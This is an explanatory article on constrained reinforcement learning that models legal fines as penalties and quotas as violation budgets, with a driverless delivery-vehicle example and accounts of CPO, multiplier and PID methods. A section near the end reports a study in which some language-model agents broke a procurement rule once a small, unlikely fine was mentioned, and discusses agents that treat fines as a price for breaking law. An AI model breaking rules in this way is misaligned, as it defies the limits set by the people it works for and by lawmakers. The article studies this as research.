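# Adapting constrained reinforcement learning when legal penalties or violation budgets change

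## How does a legal rule become a penalty or a budget?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. Each action the agent takes earns a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to raise its total score over time. Constrained reinforcement learning also keeps a second tally, usually of accidents or broken rules, and looks for the behavior that scores highest while keeping this tally low enough. Researchers have used it mostly for physical safety, but it can also represent a law. A fine charges for each violation, and a quota limits the number of violations. When the fine or quota changes, an agent that learned to drive or trade under the old figure may do the wrong thing under the new one.

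The example is a driverless vehicle that works one shift a day in a city, earns money by delivering parcels, and sometimes breaks the speed limit.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which cuts time into steps. At each step the vehicle is in some state (its position, its speed, the traffic around it, the parcels still on board). The agent picks an action, such as braking or turning, and the surroundings move to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. Each step also yields a reward, a single number; here it is the money earned at that step less running costs. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses: for every state it gives the probability of each action. Training is a search for a good policy, and "good" means a high expected total reward:

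J_R(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The E stands for the average over many runs, since traffic and the policy's choices are partly random. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. Discounting is awkward for legal purposes, because a violation in the afternoon is as much a violation as one in the morning. But γ can equal 1 when the problem has a fixed end, as Ashton (2021) notes in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*. A delivery shift has a fixed end, so the vehicle's totals below are undiscounted daily totals.

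### Costs, budgets and penalties

To bring in the speed limit, engineers add a cost: a number that the system records when the agent violates a rule, and keeps apart from the reward. For the vehicle, C(s, a) is 1 when a speeding violation occurs and 0 otherwise. Adding up costs in the same way as rewards gives J_C(π), the expected number of speeding violations per day under policy π. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is then the problem

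maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ h

where h is the budget, the largest expected total cost that a policy may have. Papers also call it the threshold or the cost limit. This is the form that Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, use for Meta-CPO, their method for adapting a policy quickly to new constrained problems.

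Even the cost function for a speed limit needs careful design. If the system records a 1 at every step above the limit, one long stretch of speeding counts as hundreds of violations, though a police officer would write one ticket. To count the stretch once, the state must include whether the vehicle was already speeding at the previous step. Ashton describes the same device for laws about sequences of actions, and warns that the state becomes unwieldy when many such laws apply at once. He classes a speed limit among the simplest laws to express; others depend on history, causation or intent, which a single running count does not capture.

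The budget is also an average. A policy with no violations on four days out of five and ten on the fifth has an expected cost of 2 per day, so it satisfies h = 2. A legal quota would normally apply to each day's violations, so an operator who faced a hard daily limit would have to set h some way below it to leave a margin. The exception is h = 0, which amounts to a flat prohibition, because costs are never negative and their average can be zero only if violations have no chance of occurring.

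The other way to bring in the law is to charge for each violation:

maximise J_R(π) − λJ_C(π)

Here λ is the penalty, the amount subtracted from reward for each unit of cost. For a fine, λ is the expected fine, which is the amount of the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If speeding carries a fine of $200 and the police catch one violation in fifty, then λ is $4. A $400 fine with half the chance of detection gives the same λ and, for an agent that maximises expected money, the same incentive. The calculation assumes that reward is in dollars and that the fine is the only consequence of a violation. If violations also raise insurance premiums or threaten the operator's permit, λ would have to include those effects.

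Suppose that the vehicle has only three policies to choose from, with these invented figures:

| Policy | Earnings per day, J_R | Violations per day, J_C | Earnings less penalties at λ = $4 | Within a budget of h = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $400 | 0 | $400 | Yes |
| Medium | $410 | 2 | $402 | Yes |
| Fast | $416 | 5 | $396 | No |

The medium policy is best under both forms. It has the highest earnings after penalties, $402, and the highest earnings of any policy with two violations or fewer, $410. The two forms would disagree if customers began to pay extra for speed and the fast policy's earnings rose to $430, with the others unchanged. The fast policy would then be worth $410 after penalties, which would make it best under the penalty form despite its five violations a day. The medium policy would remain best under the budget form however much the fast policy earned, because five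 violations exceed the budget of two.

An agent with a penalty breaks the law whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Many lawyers would object that a fine is a punishment for doing something forbidden, not the price of permission to do it. Ashton assumes that a learned policy should not break the law, which in the notation above means h = 0. The penalty form describes how a fine affects the incentives of an operator who cares only about money, but that does not mean the operator is entitled to reason that way.

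### Three changes in the law

Say the city raises the speeding fine from $200 to $300. If detection doesn't change, λ rises from $4 to $6. Better enforcement could also raise λ to $6 without new legislation, if the fine stayed at $200 and the police caught three violations in a hundred instead of two.

The regulator could instead leave the fine unchanged and cut the average number of violations that the operator's permit tolerates from two a day to one, which lowers the budget h from 2 to 1. Either change alone makes the slow policy the best of the three in the table. Traffic law seldom states a tolerated number of offences, so a more natural example of a quota is an emissions cap, which limits how many tonnes a plant may emit each year.

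When the law adds a new prohibition, engineers have to write a second cost function with its own budget. If the city closes the street outside a school to delivery vehicles, for example, no value of λ or h for speeding will keep the vehicle out, because driving slowly down that street adds nothing to the speeding count. The vehicle's old driving logs also contain no costs for the new offence until someone labels them. California imposed a prohibition of this kind when it barred Waymo's driverless taxis from state freeways after some had driven through construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports.

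The wording of a law does not reliably show which change has taken place. Cutting a speed limit from 30 to 25 miles per hour changes one number in the rule, but it also changes the cost function, because driving at 28 now counts as a violation. Indian stock exchanges penalise algorithmic traders who place too many orders for each trade they complete. In 2026 the country's securities regulator, SEBI, exempted orders for equity options priced within 40 percent of the last traded price, or within 20 rupees if that range is wider. This exemption also changes what counts, so a trading agent would need a new cost function even if the penalties stayed the same.

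When a fine or quota changes, by contrast, only one number differs, and everything the agent has learned about streets, traffic and speeding still holds. The problem of adapting a policy begins with these two changes.

### A real case: fines for driverless cars

San Francisco provides a clear example of a changed fine, though for parking rather than speeding. Waymo's driverless cars received 4,178 parking tickets there in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026, according to city data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8300 parking tickets* (2026). Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) puts the bill at $957,008, which comes to about $115 a ticket.

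The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, or SFMTA, sets the amounts. Its budget for the two years from July 2026 includes a policy of reducing fines for violations that do not affect traffic safety. SFMTA's *Fees and Fines* (2026) lists a $48 fine, from July 1, 2026, for each of three such offences: failing to curb the wheels on a hill (previously $73), parking outside the marked lines (previously $76), and repairing a vehicle on the street (previously $108). Hoodline (2025), a local news site, reported the earlier amounts when the agency proposed the cuts. The offences stayed the same, so in the notation above, C did not change and λ fell. If one in ten cars parked outside the lines gets a ticket, λ for that offence went from $7.60 to $4.80.

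Fines in the city, by contrast, had been rising. Under section 303 of the city's Transportation Code, SFMTA was to raise parking fines under the state Vehicle Code by 8 percent in each of the fiscal years 2024–25 and 2025–26, or about 17 percent in all, except where a state maximum applied. A resolution before the SFMTA board then proposed pausing the yearly increases for two years, and the new schedule lists the same amounts for July 2027 as for July 2026. An operator who trained a policy with these fines in its objective would have needed a new λ in each of three successive years, but would have had long notice each time.

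A ticket goes to the company, and it affects how the car parks only if engineers build the fine into what the software optimises. It is unclear whether any operator does this. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it is cooperating with the city and learning from its cars' mistakes, but that could describe almost any method of correction.

Under a literal reading of California's rules, the expected fine for a speeding driverless delivery vehicle is zero. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that police could issue a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car commits a moving violation. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, notes that the rules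 specify no penalties for a notice, whereas a human driver's ticket brings a fine and, after enough violations, a suspended licence.

Training the vehicle with λ = 0 for that reason would be a mistake, because the same regulations allow the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, locations, speeds and operating weather. A manufacturer can also lose its permit for repeated or severe noncompliance, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. In practice this seems closer to a budget than to a penalty, because the company may accumulate some number of notices before the DMV acts. But according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear what, if anything, the DMV would do about a notice, so an engineer would have to guess h.

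A California law of September 2026 allows courts to impose civil penalties on makers of driverless cars from July 1, 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, describes penalties for a car that obstructs first responders in an emergency for more than 30 minutes. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee, written while the bill was still before the legislature, mentions maximum amounts of $5,000 or $10,000 per violation. A company that wanted its software to take account of this law before the penalties begin would need a new cost function to record the obstructions, as well as a value for λ.

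Cho and Sun write of "dynamically changing specifications, including the safety criterion", but do not discuss fines, quotas or statutes. The closest they come to law is a remark that autonomous vehicles should follow the driving rules. Their experiments use simulated robots that have to stay inside a safe region and avoid hazards. Treating a change in their h as a change in a legal quota is an application of their work that they do not make themselves. The mathematics transfers easily, since J_C(π) ≤ h is the same constraint whether C counts steps onto a hazard or speeding offences. Their experimental results are harder to transfer, partly because a simulator records every violation as it happens, while the authorities see only some of the violations on a real street and may take months to respond.

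## What happens to the best policy when the penalty or budget changes?

An agent's best policy may stay the same when the fine rises. But if the budget is cut and the agent was using all of it, the old policy now breaks the rule. The table below illustrates both cases with the delivery vehicle. It uses new figures because the three policies in the earlier table earned almost the same amount, and these are further apart. Reward and penalty are in the same unit, say tens of dollars, and cost is again the expected number of speeding violations in a day's shift. The last four columns give reward minus penalties.

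| Policy | Reward | Cost | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | **7** | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 6 | **5** | **4** | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

### Changing the penalty

Policy A scores 10 − 6λ, policy B scores 7 − 2λ, and policy C scores 3 at any penalty. A and B tie at λ = 0.75, B and C tie at λ = 2, and B is best in between. So if the penalty rises from 1 to 1.5, the vehicle should keep driving as before. The operator pays 3 a day in expected fines instead of 2, and the number of violations stays the same. Raising the penalty to 2.5 makes C the best policy, which ends the speeding. Cutting it to 0.5 makes A the best policy, with six violations a day.

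As the penalty rises, the best policy's cost and its reward before penalties each fall or stay the same. Beutler and Ross (1985) proved this for long-run averages, not daily totals, in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*. The size of the change depends on the agent's alternatives. With only three policies to choose from, the agent changes its behavior in jumps, but a vehicle that can choose any speed might slow down a little with every increase in the penalty.

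An operator can also calculate the most it could lose by not retraining. The old policy was the best one at the old penalty, so a new policy can outperform it now only by committing fewer violations, and it cannot avoid more than the old policy commits. The loss is therefore at most the increase in λ times the old policy's cost. If λ rises from 1 to 2.5 and the vehicle keeps using B, this limit is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The actual loss is 1, because B now scores 2 and C scores 3. An operator with few violations has little to gain from retraining after a moderate rise in the fine.

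### Changing the budget

Under a budget of 4, policy A costs too much and policy B leaves half of the budget unused. The operator does best by tossing a coin each morning and running A on heads and B on tails. The expected cost is then 4 and the expected reward 8.5. Other budgets call for other mixtures:

| Budget h | Best policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 3 |
| 1 | B half the time, C half the time | 5 |
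| 2 | B | 7 |
| 3 | A a quarter of the time, B otherwise | 7.75 |
| 4 | A half the time, B half the time | 8.5 |
| 5 | A three quarters of the time, B otherwise | 9.25 |
| 6 or more | A | 10 |

Suppose the regulator cuts the budget from 4 to 3. The even mixture of A and B still uses 4, so it breaks the new limit every day the operator keeps using it. After a rise in the penalty, by contrast, the old policy is at worst less profitable than it could be. If the regulator raises the budget to 5, the old policy remains lawful but leaves part of the budget unused, earning 8.5 when 9.25 is possible.

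The vehicle can easily adapt to the budget cut from 4 to 3 by choosing at random, with unequal probabilities. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this works generally when there are finitely many states and actions and a single budget. Some best policy then takes a fixed action in every state except one, where it picks between two actions at random. For the vehicle, this state might be a junction with a fast road and a slow one. Over a range of budgets, from 2 to 6 in the example, only the probability in that state has to change.

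Cutting the budget from 4 to 1 takes it outside the range. Policy C replaces policy A in the mixture, and a vehicle that has learned only A and B cannot complete a shift without speeding. Zadorojniy and Shwartz warn that the best policy does not, in general, vary continuously with the budget.

### What a tighter budget costs

V(h) is the highest expected reward that any policy can earn within budget h. The right-hand column of the last table lists some values of V. V never decreases as h grows, because every policy that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. V is also concave, so each further unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. In the example, each of the first two units adds 2, each of the next four adds 0.75, and the rest add nothing.

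*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that, for constrained reinforcement learning in general, the best achievable expected reward is a concave function of the budget. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the best policies for two budgets gives an expected reward equal to the average of their rewards, at an expected cost no higher than the average of the budgets. The best policy for the average budget must earn at least as much reward. The formal proof replaces the coin with an occupation measure, which is the discounted frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and a single policy can reproduce the average of any two sets of them.

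The slope of V is the multiplier, the penalty that matches the budget. At h = 4 the slope is 0.75, the same penalty at which A and B tie. Paternain and colleagues showed that the two descriptions give the same value:

V(h) = the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of [ the highest J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) of any policy, plus λh ]

For h = 4, the bracket equals 9 at λ = 0.5, 8.5 at λ = 0.75 and 9 at λ = 1. Its minimum, 8.5, equals the optimal value of the constrained problem, which is what "zero duality gap" means.

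Many training algorithms adjust a multiplier as they search for the best policy, so an operator may well know its value at the old budget. It is tempting to multiply this slope by the size of a cut to predict the loss, but because V is concave, the result is only a lower bound. For a cut from h to h′,

λ(h) × (h − h′) ≤ V(h) − V(h′) ≤ λ(h′) × (h − h′)

where λ(h) is the slope at the old budget and λ(h′) the slope at the new one. For the cut from 4 to 1 the lower bound is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 and the upper bound is 2 × 3 = 6. The true loss is 8.5 − 5 = 3.5.

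Calculating the upper bound requires the multiplier at the new budget, which the operator does not have before retraining. If the operator has a policy that never breaks the rule, such as C, it can use that policy to bound the loss instead. Running the old mixture on one day in four and C on the other three uses exactly the new budget of 1 a day and earns 8.5/4 + 3 × 3/4 = 4.375. So the loss from the cut cannot exceed 8.5 − 4.375 = 4.125 a day, and the operator can comply at once while earning 0.625 a day less than the best policy for the new budget.

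### Budgets that no policy can meet

Without policy C, the lowest possible cost is 2, so a budget of 1 is infeasible. V(1) is then minus infinity by convention, and an algorithm that raises the penalty until the agent complies will never stop raising it. A simple test from Beutler and Ross is to find the policy with the lowest cost, ignoring reward, and check whether that cost exceeds the budget. If the only rule concerns speeding, a delivery vehicle can always pass this test by staying in the depot. It can't do so if a second rule requires it to provide a minimum service.

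The proof by Paternain and colleagues assumes that some policy stays strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). No policy can do this under a flat prohibition, where h = 0, because costs are never negative. This does not matter in the three-policy example, where any penalty above 2 produces C. But suppose the agent chooses how far above the speed limit to drive, a number x between 0 and 1, and earns a reward of x at a cost of x². Under a penalty of λ ≥ 0.5, the best choice is x = 1/(2λ). The agent drives 0.1 over the limit at λ = 5 and 0.01 over at λ = 50, but no finite penalty gets it to zero. Beutler and Ross mention that such cases exist and that the multiplier method cannot handle them. An engineer could solve the problem here by changing the cost function so that any speeding counts as one violation. A penalty above 1 is then enough.

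### Why a fixed penalty can miss the budget

Although the values are equal, an operator with a budget can't rely on looking up the matching penalty and training the agent on it, because no fixed penalty reliably produces the even mixture of A and B. Just below λ = 0.75 the best policy is A, which has a cost of 6, and just above it the best policy is B, which has a cost of 2. At exactly 0.75, A, B and every mixture of the two score 5.5, so the agent may learn a policy that exceeds the budget instead of the mixture that the budget requires.

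Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and two colleagues, who had proved the zero duality gap, made this point two years later in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third region between them. If the first two regions both carry a low weight in the reward, the agent neglects them. If one carries a high weight, the agent stays there permanently. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, including the correct one.

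One solution is to keep adjusting the penalty while the agent operates. In the delivery example, λ starts at 0.70 and, after each day, rises by 0.05 for every violation above 4 or falls by 0.05 for every violation below 4. On the first day the agent runs A and commits six violations, so λ rises to 0.80. On the second it runs B and commits two, so λ returns to 0.70. The two policies keep alternating and violations average 4 a day, although neither policy alone would produce that average. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that under this procedure the long-run average meets the requirement with probability one, and that the reward comes as close to the best possible as the size of the adjustments allows. An operator cannot stop the adjustments and keep the current policy, because that policy could be A, which exceeds the budget.

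A regulator might not accept a coin toss or a rota as a reason for speeding on a particular day, so suppose the operator has to pick one policy and keep to it. Add a policy D, with a reward of 8 and a cost of 4. D is now the best choice under a budget of 4. But it beats A only if λ is above 1 and beats B only if λ is below 0.5, so no penalty makes it even tie for best. In *Position*, a paper that argues for explicit constraints in deep learning, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) find the same gap in ordinary neural-network training, which also yields one model, not a mixture. They tried to train a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. Every fixed penalty they tested either missed the target or overshot it and reduced accuracy. Even where a suitable penalty exists, finding it can be slow. In another of their examples, it took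 seven complete training runs to reach a required level of sparsity.

Ramirez and colleagues also object to fixed penalties on grounds of accountability, and I think this objection is the more important one when the requirement comes from a law.

Raising a stated budget from 2 to 3 visibly relaxes the rule. Lowering a penalty coefficient can have the same effect but look like routine tuning. Penalties still suit soft preferences, where no particular level is required.

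### A fine as a price or as a limit

Whether a fine belongs in the penalty form depends on whether it is a price or, as many lawyers would insist, marks a limit that nobody should cross. The distinction gets its usual name from the title of legal scholar Robert Cooter's law review article *Prices and Sanctions* (1984).

If the fine is a price, the agent should respond to each change as shown in the first table, ignoring a rise from 1 to 1.5, not speeding at 2.5, and speeding more at 0.5. San Francisco's cut in the fine for parking outside the marked lines would have given such an agent a reason to park more carelessly. If the fine marks a limit, the agent should already be running policy C, and changing the fine should not affect it. At most, a higher fine is evidence that lawmakers consider the offence more serious than the operator had assumed, which might justify a wider safety margin.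 Both views lead to the same behavior above λ = 2, so the disagreement matters most when fines are low or rarely enforced.

Introducing a fine can also move people from one view to the other. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied day-care centers where parents sometimes collected their children late. Late arrivals rose after the centers introduced a fine and did not fall when they removed it. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, summarise the proposed explanation that the fine had turned the extra care into a commodity. This contradicts the result of Beutler and Ross only if the parents had treated lateness as free before the fine. If they had been observing a limit, the fine replaced h = 0 with a small λ, which is a move from C to A in the example.

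Some language models respond similarly. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a supplier under a rule that required environmental certification. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten models complied every time. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100 percent. Even the models whose compliance fell did not consistently choose the cheaper option. Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18 percent of the time when the prompt described certification as optional, an audit as likely and the fine as $7,200, although compliance was then cheaper. The fine appeared only in the prompt,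 and the models had not been trained with it as a penalty.

The engineers who train an agent by reinforcement learning decide which view it follows. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not value money by default, so a fine has no effect on them unless someone builds it into their objective. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that agents that accept law as binding in itself have the advantage that they would comply even where there are no sanctions. Such agents fit Ashton's assumption that h = 0 whatever the fine.

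### Compliance on average and compliance every day

Because a budget limits only the average, the even mixture of A and B can meet a budget of 4 and still break a daily maximum of 4. If A commits exactly six violations on every shift and B exactly two, the operator exceeds the maximum on half of its days. Running B every day would comply, but would reduce the reward from 8.5 to 7.

There may be a way to give up less reward. If the vehicle could drive like A in the morning and like B in the afternoon, it would commit three violations and then one, so every day would end at exactly 4 and the reward could still be 8.5. Because this schedule has the same averages as the coin toss, engineers have to train for it by scoring each day separately and letting the agent see how many violations it has already committed.

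Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested this approach in August 2026. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights creatures, and an episode is one complete game. In their main test a violation was the killing of a harmless animal, an easy source of food. They compared four training methods:

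- a penalty for each violation, in some versions with an early end to the game
- a fixed weight on violations, at five different levels
- a penalty that the algorithm adjusts until average violations meet a budget
- a per-episode limit, under which the game score counts almost in full up to the limit and hardly at all beyond it

Every run lasted a billion steps, with three random seeds per setting, and the researchers then counted violations in about 2,400 episodes for each. On average score against average violations, the four methods were indistinguishable. The distribution across episodes differed, as three agents with similar scores show:

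| Training | Mean score | Episodes with more than one kill | Mean kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode limit of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Adjusted penalty, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The gap between the first two rows is small, and the agent in the second row was trained only to average half a kill per episode, not to stay within one kill in each episode. A second test, which limited how much wood the agent could cut, gave a much larger gap, with the agent exceeding the limit in 10 percent of episodes after per-episode training and 55 percent with the adjusted penalty. But Singh and colleagues consider this the weaker test, because the benefit of cutting extra wood barely exceeded the small penalty for it, and one training run collapsed. A third test, on attacking distant enemies, was uninformative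 because even an unrestricted agent hardly ever attacked them.

A control experiment supports their explanation. They gave an agent with a fixed weight the same running total of violations that the per-episode agent could see, but its worst episodes were no better than those of similar agents without the total. So the running total is not enough without an objective that scores each episode separately.

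They also loosened the per-episode limit from 1 to 2 and then to 4. The mean score fell from 34.15 to 34.00 to 33.24, while kills in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 2.10. Loosening a limit cannot lower the best achievable score, since the old policy is still allowed. The decline must therefore come from imperfect training or chance. V(h) describes the best possible policy, and a trained agent may fall short of it.

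All of this comes from one game, whose rules were set by the researchers rather than a legislature. Singh and colleagues accept averaging for a power or bandwidth budget, where they write that a good episode offsets a bad one. The same is true of an annual emissions cap within the year, since a tonne saved in October makes up for an extra tonne in March. But driving carefully later does not cancel a speeding offence.

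## Why not simply retrain under the new rule?

Operators can often retrain. If a city announces a rule change months ahead and the engineers have a good simulator, they can retrain a self-driving vehicle before the rule takes effect, without its mistakes harming anyone. Retraining is less practical when the vehicle has to learn on real roads, when rules change often, or when each new policy needs long testing before use.

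Engineers can train a new policy from scratch. They can also continue from the old policy, either with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which keeps each small policy update within the budget where possible, or with a multiplier method, which adjusts a penalty until violations meet the budget. A changed fine is the simplest case because engineers only have to put the new λ into the objective and resume ordinary training.

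With a budget, the algorithm must also learn how strongly to discourage violations, and a guess can go badly wrong. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced CPO, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot earned its reward but committed an enormous number of violations. Raising the penalty to 5 kept violations low, but the robot never learned to earn any reward.

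### One step of CPO

The policy in these experiments is a neural network, whose behavior depends on thousands of numbers called parameters. CPO runs the current policy for a while, uses the results to change the parameters slightly, and repeats. If Δ is the change in the parameters, each step solves this problem:

maximise gᵀΔ subject to ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ and b + aᵀΔ ≤ 0

The vector g contains the rate at which expected reward rises with each parameter, so gᵀΔ is the predicted gain in reward. The vector a contains the same rates for cost. The current cost exceeds the budget by b = J_C − h, which is negative when the policy has budget to spare. The condition b + aᵀΔ ≤ 0 therefore requires the predicted cost after the step to be within the budget.

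The other condition, ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ, is the trust region. The matrix H measures how strongly the parameters affect the policy's action probabilities, and δ limits how far those probabilities may move in one step. CPO needs this limit because g and a are accurate only near the current policy.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's policy has just two parameters. The first controls speed and the second the choice of route. Let g = (1, 1), so that raising either parameter by 1 adds 1 to the reward, and let a = (1, 0), so that only speed affects violations. With H equal to the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, the trust region allows any step of length 1 or less. The current policy commits 9 violations a day. The best step then depends on the budget:

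| Budget h | Step Δ | Change in reward | New cost | Implied penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.71, 0.71) | +1.41 | 9.71 | 0 |
| 9.5 | (0.50, 0.87) | +1.37 | 9.5 | 0.42 |
| 9 | (0, 1) | +1 | 9 | 1 |
| 8.5 | (−0.50, 0.87) | +0.37 | 8.5 | 1.58 |
| 5 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 8 | none is high enough |

At h = 10 the budget does not affect the choice, so CPO takes the step that raises reward fastest. At h = 8.5 its step slows the vehicle down but improves the route enough to raise the reward. The last column shows the penalty per violation that would lead an agent with no budget to choose the same step within the trust region. CPO recalculates this penalty at every step, whereas a multiplier method carries its penalty over from one step to the next.

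At h = 5 the excess is 4, and no step of length 1 can reduce the cost by more than 1. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and minimises aᵀΔ within the trust region:

Δ = −√(2δ / aᵀH⁻¹a) · H⁻¹a

In the example, this step is (−1, 0), which lowers violations from 9 to 8 a day. The vehicle needs at least four such steps to reach 5. To collect data for them, it has to run policies that commit 9, 8, 7 and 6 violations a day, all over the new limit.

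A gradual cut would leave the operator with more reward. If the regulator lowered the budget by half a violation at a time, the vehicle would reach 5 violations in eight ordinary steps, each raising reward by 0.37, assuming g and a stay the same. After an abrupt cut, reward would fall by 1 in each of the first four steps and rise by 1 in each of the next four, ending where it began. But the gradual cut allows more violations along the way.

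These predictions come from a limited sample of experience, so CPO checks each proposed step before accepting it. If the sample suggests that the new policy would leave the trust region or break the cost condition, a backtracking line search shortens the step until it passes.

Achiam and colleagues also proved a limit on how far an ordinary step can exceed the budget:

J_C(new policy) ≤ h + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

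Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, when the new policy, rather than the old one, chooses a single action. The bound is loose, allowing an excess of up to 1,400 times ε at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. It also does not cover recovery steps, which a sharp budget cut requires.

In the 2017 experiments that introduced constrained policy optimization (CPO), it kept simulated robots' costs close to the limit throughout training, and did so more consistently than a multiplier method. Ray, Achiam and Amodei found the reverse on Safety Gym, a harder set of simulated tasks they introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. CPO failed to meet the cost limit on nearly all 18 constrained tasks. Its average excess over the limit was 59 percent of the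 excess for an agent trained without any limit, compared with 2 to 3 percent for two multiplier methods. CPO earned 78 percent of the unconstrained agent's reward, while the multiplier methods earned 24 and 33 percent. The researchers blame approximation errors in CPO. They had also left out a component of the 2017 version that added a safety margin by predicting failures.

### Adjusting a multiplier

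The daily adjustment of λ in the previous section is one case of a general rule, which a multiplier method applies after each batch of experience:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − h))

The learning rate η sets how strongly λ responds to each violation above or below the budget.

In the three-policy example, cutting the budget from 4 to 1 requires λ to rise from 0.75, where A and B tie, to 2, where B and C tie. Let η again be 0.05, and let the vehicle switch at once to the best policy for each new λ. The old mixture of A and B commits 4 violations, 3 too many, so the first update raises λ to 0.90. The vehicle then runs B, which commits 2 violations, one too many, so each update raises λ by 0.05. λ reaches 2 after 22 more updates, or 23 in all. If each update takes a day, the vehicle commits 48 violations in those 23 days, while the rule allows 23. Afterwards λ stays near 2, and the vehicle alternates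 between B and C, averaging one violation a day.

The excess of 25 does not depend on the order in which the vehicle uses its policies. Each violation over the budget raises λ by η, so the total excess is the required rise in λ divided by η, here 1.25 / 0.05. By the same calculation, a learning rate ten times as high would cut the excess to about a tenth. Both results assume that the agent finds the best policy for each penalty immediately, but a neural network takes many updates to find it.

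### Overshoot and PID control

Because the policy changes slowly, the penalty λ tends to overshoot. It keeps rising while violations exceed the budget, even if they are already falling, so it peaks just as they reach the budget. The agent then cuts violations well below what the rule requires and gives up reward to do so. Once violations are under the budget, λ falls, eventually so far that the agent breaks the limit again.

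*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks. Raising the learning rate made the swings smaller and shorter, but at high rates the penalty jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward.

They borrowed a remedy from industrial control, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

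λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − h) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − previous J_C))

I is the running total of past excess, which the algorithm never lets fall below zero. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary multiplier method. The K_P term responds to the current excess and disappears as soon as the excess does. The K_D term responds to rising costs even while they are under the budget, so it can act before they exceed it. The running total is still necessary because the other two terms are zero once costs settle at the budget, and the agent may still need a penalty to keep costs there.

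In the delivery example, with K_I = 0.05, K_P = 0.5, no K_D term and a running total that starts at 15, λ begins at 0.75. After one day over the new budget, λ jumps to 2.40 and the vehicle stops speeding. But the day without violations lowers λ to 0.35, so the vehicle runs A and commits six violations on the third day, and again on the fifth. It settles into alternating between B and C in the second week, sooner than under the ordinary rule but with worse days before then.

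The robots in the experiments changed their behavior more gradually than this, and Stooke and colleagues smoothed the K_P and K_D terms. In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the K_P term damped the swings at each of four cost limits, from 50 to 200. Adding the K_D term removed the overshoot.

Later tests were less favorable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between it and the ordinary multiplier method, even after much tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) found that results depend heavily on K_D. In a task where a simulated car pushes a box, the violation rate was 51 percent at K_D = 1 and almost 100 percent at K_D = 0.001. In May 2026, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* still called unstable multipliers a widely recognised problem.

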